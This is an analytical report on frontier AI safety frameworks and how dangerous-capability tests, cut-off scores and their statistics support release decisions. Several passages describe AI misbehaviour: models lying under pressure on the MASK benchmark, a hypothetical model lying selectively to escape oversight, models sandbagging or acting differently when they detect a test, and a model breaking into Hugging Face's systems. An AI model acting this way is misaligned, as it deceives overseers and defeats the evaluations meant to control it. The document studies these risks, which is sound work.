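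Before setting thresholds, OpenAI decides which dangers to track closely. Each must meet five criteria: the harm is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI can build or adopt tests for it. Dangers that fall short can become "research categories", which have no High or Critical level. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this group, partly because OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This approach is honest, but it means that tracked risks are closely linked to tests partly because OpenAI closely tracks only risks it can test. Manipulation has no worked-out tiers in the governance framework, although the framework names it as a systemic risk, as the EU's code does. OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before release.

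On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The announcement came after a model broke into Hugging Face's systems and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The framework's basic design dates from 2023, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says the same of most of the old text, but the April 2025 version removed two lower levels, dropped persuasion and rewrote the criteria for what to track.

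No replacement had appeared by late autumn, so Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to be the operative text. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9. On September 28, the company was still working on a framework for the safety arguments it wants before large training runs, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Version 2 responds to a Critical capability by halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the length of the halt depends on a standard that OpenAI had yet to write. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

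### How Anthropic moved from tests to arguments

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years, and readers can follow the company's thinking about tests in unusual detail through the changelog.

In version 1 of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic specified evaluations in advance. Testers were to use 1 percent of computing power for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed as safe would still be safe if Anthropic scaled it up by that factor. For autonomy, the policy named placeholder tasks. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, from March 2024, defines the warning sign as passing at least half of the tasks, with a success rate of at least 10 percent on each. Claude 3 Opus failed at least three of the five, so it did not meet the threshold.

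A year later, the company reviewed its own compliance. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) still lists the places where it fell short:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks without changing the policy, which by one reading it had to do.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
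- In one domain, the testers hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they had no technique for predicting it with confidence.

Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. One lesson it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility.

In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the prespecified evaluations with a required "affirmative case", a reasoned argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. It also replaced the 1 percent figure and the sixfold buffer with general requirements, such as matching the effort that a real adversary would make. Anthropic demoted the autonomy threshold to a "checkpoint", so a model that reached it would get more testing but would no longer automatically get stronger safeguards.

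In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy dropped another commitment, which was to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company built models at the current one. Anthropic judged that this added needless complexity, since dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised only to reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Outsiders reading version 1 could expect to see the next set of tests before the models that would need them, but version 2.1 gave them no basis for expecting this.

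The affirmative case then became hard to make. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. Until then, the policy had rested on what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and commits unconditionally only to its own plans.

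Anthropic now writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, but doesn't specify how they should make that argument.

The four updates since February haven't reversed this, though some made the thresholds more exact. Version 3.3, from May, revised the definition of novel weapons. The current text specifies harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and a task that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for automated research twice. These definitions help a reader picture the danger, but they don't identify an experiment that would show whether a model poses it, and it isn't realistic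 to recruit a few hundred of the world's leading specialists for a comparison.

### The argument over fixing tests in advance

Anthropic gave three reasons in 2024 for dropping prespecified tests. Its most accurate tests changed so often that getting the board to approve them in advance was impractical. A fixed test might miss a risk that emerged later. It might also be too strict and trigger safeguards for a model that was still far from dangerous.

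The autonomy tasks are an example of a threshold that was too strict. Anthropic chose it as a placeholder while it learned more, and later decided that a model at that level wouldn't need the stronger protections. If a model had passed the tasks in the meantime, the company would have had to either spend months building defenses it no longer thought necessary or rewrite its policy under pressure.

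When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added a further, scientific reason. Its models had come close to some thresholds, and the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The trial's results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

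This is good evidence that a score on a quick biology test can't prove danger. It is a weaker argument against announcing what the company will do when a model reaches that score. Anthropic sensibly responded to its uncertainty by applying the stronger safeguards. It could have adopted a rule beforehand that any model passing these tests would be treated as over the threshold until better evidence showed otherwise. The outcome would have been the same, but outsiders could have predicted it.

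Someone who reads version 3.4 before a model comes out can't name a test result that would oblige Anthropic to do anything, or show afterwards that a high score has put the company in breach of its commitments. In the 2024 review, a three-day delay was identifiable as a shortfall only because version 1 set a deadline, and the missing buffer only because version 1 gave a number. The new policy still sets deadlines for its reports, but it sets no comparable cutoffs for the scores in them.

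Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility "creates a challenge", because developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is. It would prefer outside bodies to judge whose arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If a risk report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it.

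Williams and Freund cautiously side with Anthropic. They think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That seems right, but a company can be honest about its constraints and still say which tests it will run. Anthropic's reasons are strong objections to writing a list of tests into a policy that should last for years, but much weaker objections to publishing a list a few weeks before testing a particular model.

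Such a list could deal with most of the difficulties. Anthropic could change the tests from one model to the next, so they wouldn't have to become outdated. It could require stronger safeguards after a high score but still consider other evidence after a low one, in case the tests had missed a risk. It wouldn't have to publish the questions, which in biology could themselves be dangerous. The remaining drawback is that a strict rule would give some models safeguards they didn't need, and the delays would hurt a company in a close race. That is a serious commercial objection, and it may be a safety objection too if less careful rivals pull ahead. But it is an objection to being bound by a result, and it has little to do with how quickly tests go out of date.

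### Capability thresholds and deployment thresholds

Some of the confusion in comparing frameworks comes from using "threshold" for two things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, separates thresholds for enabling capability from thresholds for acceptable deployment. The first kind marks the point at which a model could make a severe harm possible without safeguards, and the second marks the point at which the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough for release.

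Larkfield, the invented company with the twenty simulated networks, has both a capability threshold and a deployment threshold. The capability threshold has a cut-off of two breached networks. The deployment threshold consists of the filter and security conditions for still releasing a model that reaches that cut-off. The two thresholds need different tests. Staff measure capability on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but they measure readiness for deployment with every refusal and filter switched on, while someone tries to get past them.

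OpenAI's High level is a capability threshold, while its deployment threshold requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To judge this, OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen, picks safeguards against each, and chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. For ordinary chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's recommended standard is a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

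A deployment threshold can change while the capability threshold stays the same. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer. A model with unchanged scores could therefore need fewer safeguards after a competitor's release.

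Deployment thresholds matter more as models improve. Anthropic can no longer make a strong case from its quick tests that the biological risk is low, and OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cybersecurity before it assessed Astra. Once a company treats its models as past a capability threshold, retesting at that level won't change the release decision. The decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the wording used to judge them, "sufficiently minimize" and "strong argument", is looser than any of the capability thresholds in the table.

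### xAI's limit on lying

xAI did put a number on acceptable deployment, the 50 percent limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark. The limit was already in its August 2025 framework, as a criterion for the risk of losing control of a model, on the reasoning that a model that deceives people is harder to oversee.

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built MASK to distinguish lying from being wrong. Testers first ask the model neutral questions to find out what it believes. Then they pressure it to say something else, for example by asking it to play a spokesperson with something to hide. The model has lied if it contradicts the belief it expressed earlier, but not if it dodges the question.

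The number made it easy to follow how xAI's models were doing. Its model card for Grok 4, published in the same month as the limit, reported a dishonesty rate of 43 percent. Grok 4 Fast followed in September with 47 percent. In November, Grok 4.1 scored 49 percent with extended reasoning and 46 percent without. All of them met the criterion. But the rate had moved most of the way to the limit in three months, and the last result was too close to call. On a thousand questions, roughly the size of MASK's public set, the standard error of a 49 percent score is

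√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000) ≈ 0.016

which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The true rate could easily have been above 50 percent. A careful framework would have set the limit lower to allow for this, or required the whole margin to fall below it.

xAI didn't explain why lying half the time under pressure should be acceptable, and it is hard to think of a reason. The limit was also above the score of the model that xAI already had on the market, so it didn't force any change when the company adopted it.

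The larger problem is that a MASK score, whether 49 percent or 10 percent, is poor evidence about loss of control. A model that plays a dishonest spokesperson because its instructions call for one is showing a kind of obedience, and it may score badly yet never act against its developer. A model acting to escape oversight would have good reason to be truthful in nearly every conversation and lie only about the few things that mattered, so its score could be excellent. A developer could also bring the rate down by training the model to dodge awkward questions, without making it more honest.

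Although MASK is a weak proxy, the numeric limit was still useful. MASK is public, so anyone with access to the model could repeat the measurement without xAI's help. Critics could also dispute the limit, the benchmark and the margin of error, which they can't do when a criterion has none of these. If Grok 4.1 had scored 55 percent, xAI would have had to delay it, retrain it, change the limit or publicly break its own rule. xAI dropped the number in June 2026, so a model with that score would no longer exceed any published limit.

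## What it takes to turn a threshold into a test with a cut-off score

A company has to start from the threat model to get a cut-off score that tracks the danger better than xAI's limit on dishonesty did. It breaks the attack into stages, finds the stage that few people have the skill to carry out, and chooses a proxy task for that stage. It then decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's best performance, sets a score with a safety margin, and states what will happen if a model reaches that score. Each step rests on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should publish and defend these assumptions, because otherwise a reassuring result shows only how the model did on the test.

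### Finding the stage that matters

Larkfield's threat model has four stages: breaking into the utility's office network, crossing to the pump controls, stopping the pumps and collecting a ransom. As an illustration, suppose that the gang's chances at these stages without a model are 50, 2, 60 and 50 percent, each assuming that it got through the stages before. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.3 percent of the time:

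0.5 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.003

A model that made the break-in certain would only double this figure. A model that raised the chance of crossing to the pump controls from 2 to 20 percent would multiply it by ten, so the crossing is the stage to test. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the same arithmetic for nine kinds of cyberattack. To save work, they didn't ask experts how AI would change a stage that attackers already get through at least 85 percent of the time. Making success at such a stage certain would raise the total by only about 18 percent at most.

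Another way to find the bottleneck is to look at the resources each step takes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Rodriguez and others counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the attacker's resources.

All this assumes that Larkfield has thought of every route to the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think a company might be able to justify that assumption for misuse, since its staff only have to find the routes that attackers would find. The assumption is much harder to justify for an AI system acting on its own, which may notice routes that no human has considered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice, adds that companies usually test one model at a time, but even an ordinary criminal could use one model for ideas and another for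 the details.

### Choosing the proxy task

Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the dangerous task is impossible without the skill that the proxy measures. Larkfield's simulated networks don't meet this condition if the gang can phone the utility's maintenance contractor and talk an engineer into giving up a remote login. A model that breached none of the networks might still write the gang an excellent script for that call.

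Treating success as a warning requires a different assumption, that the simulated networks are about as hard as real ones. They may be simpler, with fewer alarms and no staff to notice something odd. A proxy can support one of these conclusions without supporting the other, so a company should specify which one it intends to draw.

The Forum describes three approaches that differ in cost and realism. The cheapest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the company has already judged safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment, like Larkfield's, tests the scarce skill directly and takes up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are unclear. A threat simulation runs through much of the attack, so it doesn't depend on having picked the right bottleneck, but the Forum warns that it may be too expensive to repeat for every model. A sensible company would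 use the benchmark comparison to clear models that are plainly weaker than their predecessors, and save simulations for models near a threshold.

### How hard to push the model

The effort that testers put into elicitation can decide the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the flaws of a common type in a security benchmark. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. If the cut-off score had been between 5 and 71 percent, the model would have been below it in the first test and above it in the second.

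Elicitation is still difficult. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, and found that prompts chosen for working well on one model could do little better than chance on another. A company that reuses old prompts on a new model may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

The Forum advises testers to match the effort that realistic attackers would make, given their resources and alternatives. Testers should also allow for techniques that people discover after release, or treat the result as valid only for a limited time.

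For misuse, then, Larkfield's staff only need to get more out of the model than the gang could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, especially if the staff can retrain the model and the gang can't. The staff lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. To test for the risk of a model acting on its own, the staff would have to find the limit of what the model can do, and nobody knows how to tell when they have reached it.

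The number of attempts is part of elicitation, and it changes scores a great deal. As an illustration, take a model with a 10 percent chance of breaching a network on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With five attempts it would be 41 percent, and with thirty, 96 percent. The number of attempts does vary this much in companies' tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines a Gemini report in which Google counted a challenge as solved after one success in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity, and an Anthropic result based on 30 attempts per challenge.

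Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If the model can always breach one network in ten and never the other nine, the score stays at 10 percent however many attempts it gets. Real models probably fall between these extremes. The test should allow many attempts if the threat model is a gang that can retry unnoticed, but only one if a failed attempt would set off an alarm.

### What zero successes rule out

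Suppose Larkfield's model breaches none of the twenty networks. To see what that rules out, Larkfield can look for the highest true success rate that would still produce zero successes 5 percent of the time. As an illustration:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

At 95 percent confidence, the model could still breach up to about 14 percent of networks like these. With one breach, which Larkfield also counts as "ruled out", the limit rises to about 22 percent. When there are no successes, dividing three by the number of tasks gives the approximate limit. To lower the limit to 1 percent, Larkfield would need 299 networks without a breach, a figure from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

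The usual formula for error bars, the one behind the three-point margin on Grok 4.1's score, hides this uncertainty, because it gives a score of zero an error bar of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula is unreliable for small tests in general. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For zero successes in twenty, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16 percent. (The 14 percent above is lower because it puts the whole 5 percent chance of error on one side.)

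Many test developers never choose a formula. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly on pass-fail rates, and that benchmarks typically give no confidence interval. A reported "0%" can't be interpreted without the number of tasks, since it could mean zero out of five or one out of three hundred, rounded down.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows a better way to report a zero. An evaluation method raised no false alarms in 20 cases, which gives the same upper limit of 13.9 percent. The method passed because this limit was below the 20 percent tolerance fixed in advance. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that the method never raises false alarms. If the tolerance had been 10 percent, zero false alarms in 20 cases would not have been enough to pass.

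The 14 percent is an upper limit on the model's success rate only for networks like the twenty tested, with the same tools, prompts and number of attempts. It is therefore compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's view that evaluations can't set upper limits on a model's capabilities. Kaur also stresses that a measured rate depends on the whole test procedure as well as the model. No calculation covers a method of attack that the testers didn't try. A success is easier to interpret than a failure, because it proves that the model can do at least that much.

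### Setting the cut-off score and the margin

A cut-off score needs a reference point outside the test. The Forum reports that developers often use the performance of human experts. If a novice using the model performs well below expert level on the key tasks, developers take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. They also use results from more realistic simulations, or experts' judgment with a margin added. Using experts as the reference assumes that people below expert level couldn't do serious harm, and the threat model has to justify that assumption.

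Suppose Larkfield's experts decide that a model able to breach one network in five is dangerous and that one in twenty is tolerable. As a further illustration, these are the chances of error under three rules:

| Rule for treating the threshold as reached | Dangerous model passes | Tolerable model gets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 breach in 20 networks | 1% | 64% |
| At least 2 breaches in 20 networks | 7% | 26% |
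| At least 7 breaches in 60 networks | 3% | 3% |

With twenty networks, Larkfield can make one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common, but with sixty it can make both rare. If it can't use more networks, it should probably choose the strictest rule, since an unnecessary filter does much less harm than leaving a city without water. But that rule would flag most tolerable models, and a company that expects constant false alarms will be tempted to explain away a real one.

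These percentages account only for chance variation. A safety margin must also allow for better elicitation after release and capability growth before the next test. Many frameworks rely on warning signs, which are simpler skills that should appear well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between them may be smaller than expected, so a model could cross it between two tests, or that both skills may appear together. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer ran into this problem. Until someone can reliably predict what a model can do after scaling, a short expiry date on each result is easier to defend than a precise-looking margin.

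### How much a pass should reassure

Whether a model that passes is safe also depends on how likely it was to be dangerous beforehand. For another illustration, suppose that Larkfield's experts put the chance that the model is capable of the attack at 30 percent before testing. The test misses 20 percent of capable models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. After a pass, the chance that the model is capable is

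(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

If the test flags the model, the chance that the model is capable rises to 77 percent. Now suppose the next model is much stronger, and the experts put the chance at 70 percent before testing. If that model passes the same test, the chance falls only to 34 percent. A company can therefore get the same result from the same test and have much less reason to feel safe than it had a year earlier.

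Larkfield would have to guess the 20 percent. Nobody has a collection of models known to be capable of shutting down a water utility, so nobody can count how many the test misses.

In Kaur's analysis, a test is still worth running if safe and unsafe models perform very differently on it. If an attack method succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a failed attack is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, a failed attack is only one and a half times as likely. A company that reports only how often its testers' attacks succeed leaves out the comparison between safe and unsafe models that readers need.

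Rare harms are even harder to test for. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, that produces no harmful answers. This result reduces the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 by a factor of about fourteen, but it reduces the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by less than a quarter. For much rarer harms, no realistic budget would cover enough prompts of the same kind, so the company needs a more sensitive test or another kind of evidence.

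### Pairing the score with a safeguard

The last step is to state what follows from each result. According to the Forum, developers sometimes preregister their tests, writing down the methods, scoring rules and analysis before they begin. It adds that this may be undesirable because testers often find design flaws only after the test has begun. That is a good reason to allow changes, but a company can record each change and why it was made. Without the original plan, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed a flaw in the test or moved the cut-off.

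Barnett and Thiergart also want regulators to stop development if a company doesn't list its assumptions or if outside experts find its defense of them inadequate. They say developers can't currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems that act on their own, so a strict version of the rule would halt work on high-risk systems now. Someone who opposes a halt can still support requiring a published list, which would help critics find where a rule-out is weakest.

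The response also needs a number. Larkfield promised not to release a flagged model until new filters had stopped dangerous requests in a second round of tests, but it didn't specify how many requests they had to stop. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairs of indicators to fill this gap. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example by a benchmark score. A key control indicator measures the safeguards, for example by how often attackers get past them. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, development can continue only once the control indicator has reached its own.

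Both thresholds come from a risk tolerance, the amount of harm the company or society will accept. Once two of these three values are fixed, a risk model determines the third. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example: if an AI model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, its developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. They concede that such links are still hard to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nevertheless uses the paired indicators to assess what companies have published.

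Control indicators can mislead in the same way as capability scores. If a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The indicator should therefore measure what a persistent attacker achieves. Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that models that could do harm on their own won't do so, but in early 2025 they knew of no method that could provide it with high confidence.

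### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Capability thresholds are a compromise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that limits on risk itself would be the most direct guide, but that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Aviation can set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because it has long records of failures that engineers understand. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit where Campos and several coauthors work, have tried to estimate AI risk from expert judgment instead.

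In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a small pilot study with five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each puzzle, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware to attack a large company if it used a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. Professional forecasters put the chance without a model at 25 percent. The experts put it at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

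The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed more as the puzzles got harder. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest team about four hours, the more worried group's final estimates were 55 to 60 percent, and the other group's was 33 percent. The more worried group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and that a model that could solve such a puzzle would supply it. The other group thought that puzzles are too neat to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems. Only seven experts finished, and the researchers dropped two for misreading the question. The groups had fifteen minutes for each puzzle. Because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimates each time.

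The later study of nine kinds of attack translates scores into expected yearly damage. Nine human experts gave estimates for one kind, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For the others, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the roles of five imaginary experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. On the ransomware attack, the simulated experts stayed close to the humans on probabilities but were up to 70 percent lower on quantities such as the number of attackers. These errors multiply. Someone who is 70 percent too low on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack will underestimate the total 37-fold:

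1 / (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 37

In the study, some of the human experts' estimates of how much AI would raise the total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

That advice is right, so nobody should set a cut-off score from these models yet. But the models are still useful. The pilot traced the disagreement to a specific question, whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks, which an uplift study could help answer better than more puzzles would. Numerical predictions can also be proved wrong, unlike words such as "significant". Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its builders know they have something to fix.

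### Tests that stop working

A test becomes saturated when the leading models score near the top. It can still show that a model has a skill, but it can no longer rule the skill out or measure how much better the next model is. Anthropic's quick biology tests were saturated by early 2026. The mapping from Cybench has the same weakness, because all models that solve the hardest puzzle get the same estimate, even if some are better than others.

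The Forum says that developers usually respond with harder tests. Until those exist, a company may be unable to measure an AI's capabilities in the range that matters most. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this mathematically. In the model, testers' chance of detecting a danger falls to 10 percent beyond a certain level of capability, perhaps because they lack the resources to build new tests. Their estimates then fall further behind what the AI can do, and the testers become less likely to notice that it has crossed a threshold.

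Models can also recognize when they are being tested. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked twelve models to tell them apart. If given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test about 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

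The models were answering a direct question, so this doesn't show that they consider whether they're being tested unprompted, or that they act on their answer. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected a test in roughly 9 percent of transcripts from one alignment test, though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Evidence on behavior is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied by more than 1 percent, and another in which voiced awareness had a limited effect.

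Even so, recognition could bias a result in either direction. A model might do badly on purpose to appear less capable, or behave well because someone is watching. It might also do something harmful because it thinks the network is fake. Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem. Kaur points out that if a model decides once that it is in a test and adjusts all its answers accordingly, the whole set can measure little more than that one decision. If deliberate failure or weak elicitation raised the share of capable models that Larkfield's test misses from 20 to 50 percent, a pass would leave a 19 percent chance that the model is capable, about twice the earlier figure, and no one could detect the change from the score.

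## The tests behind decisions on biological and chemical weapons

Biology has the longest public record of dangerous-capability tests. For one release, Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic published a system card that gives many of its cut-off scores beside the results and the decision, so outsiders can follow most of the steps from test to decision. Chemical weapons have had much less attention. Anthropic wrote in the same system card that it ran no chemical tests itself and relied on analyses by government institutes in Britain and the United States.

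### What each kind of test stands for

The usual threat model is a person or small group with basic scientific training who tries to make and release a known biological agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) matches kinds of test to parts of that attempt, and the companies' own reports fill in the rest:

- Knowledge questions, mostly multiple choice, cover what the attacker would have to learn first.
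- Laboratory troubleshooting questions cover the moment when a procedure fails and a beginner can't see why. On the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, expert virologists average 22.1 percent in their own specialties.
- Long agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools, cover design and planning that would otherwise take a trained person.
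- Expert red-teaming, in which biosecurity specialists question the model at length, covers ideas and judgment, for which there is no answer key.
- Uplift trials come closest to the wording of the thresholds, and can cover getting hold of materials as well as troubleshooting.

Companies mostly use the less expensive kinds of test. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' reports for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Automatically graded questions made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg rate the virology test well above the other common question sets because it tests practical know-how. In one of the other sets, models have to find errors that the test's builders inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct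 version.

None of this covers skill at the bench or access to an equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg therefore take the same view of the question sets as OpenAI, that a low score is reassuring and a high one ambiguous. Uplift trials would reveal more, but they are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found one among seven companies in July 2025, and it was Anthropic's. (Ho and Berg also mention an older, text-based trial for Meta's Llama 3.)

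### Two judgments by OpenAI

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which is the High threshold in its framework. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, and it matched or clearly beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below High, a decision it made by judgment, without naming a score that would have put the model over the threshold.

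Three months later, OpenAI made the opposite decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer terminal. It rated the system High in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, which it called a precaution. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This decision also came down to judgment, and it's hard to see from the two statements why only ChatGPT agent was rated High, since "on the cusp" and "no definitive evidence" describe much the same state of knowledge.

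### Anthropic's uplift trial and its cut-off

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 came between the two and was supported by quantitative results. The company gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had either Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both with their safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

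The control group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic reports these as multiples of the control score, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated multiples of 2.8 or less as acceptable and multiples of 5 or more as significant additional risk. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error.

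Opus 4's score of 2.53 was in the acceptable range under the written rule. But Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8 threshold for a rule-out, so it took the more cautious option and released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its package of filters against misuse and security for the model's weights.

The statistics support that caution. The Opus 4 and control averages each carry a margin of 13 points. If these are standard errors, the margin on the multiple is roughly

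2.53 × √((13/25)² + (13/63)²) ≈ 1.4

so the true multiple could easily have been anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9. If the 13 points describe the spread among participants instead, the margin shrinks to about 0.5, which still takes in 2.8. The multiple also depends heavily on how the control group happened to do. Had its members averaged 20 percent, the same Opus 4 plans would have scored 3.15.

In this trial, no model could have reached the upper line for significant risk if the scale stopped at 100 percent. Ho and Berg point out that five times 25 percent is 125 percent, and that Anthropic doesn't give the range of possible scores. Anthropic's alternative trigger, a raw gain of 0.8, would have required a score of 105 percent (25 plus 80).

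The other tests on the same card pointed in several directions:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8 times control acceptable; 5 times is significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Two long virology tasks | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Expert level or better on 27 | 17 | 17 |
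| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close to human level |
| Getting a design past DNA suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Red-teaming by Deloitte | None | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, too little to matter |

The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to follow. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold and released it without ASL-3. But both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule was to evaluate further, and it beat the experts at troubleshooting. Its uplift score came from an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. The conclusion may well have been right, since Sonnet 4 trailed Opus 4 on most of the listed tests, but reaching it from the scores requires a judgment about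 which tests count.

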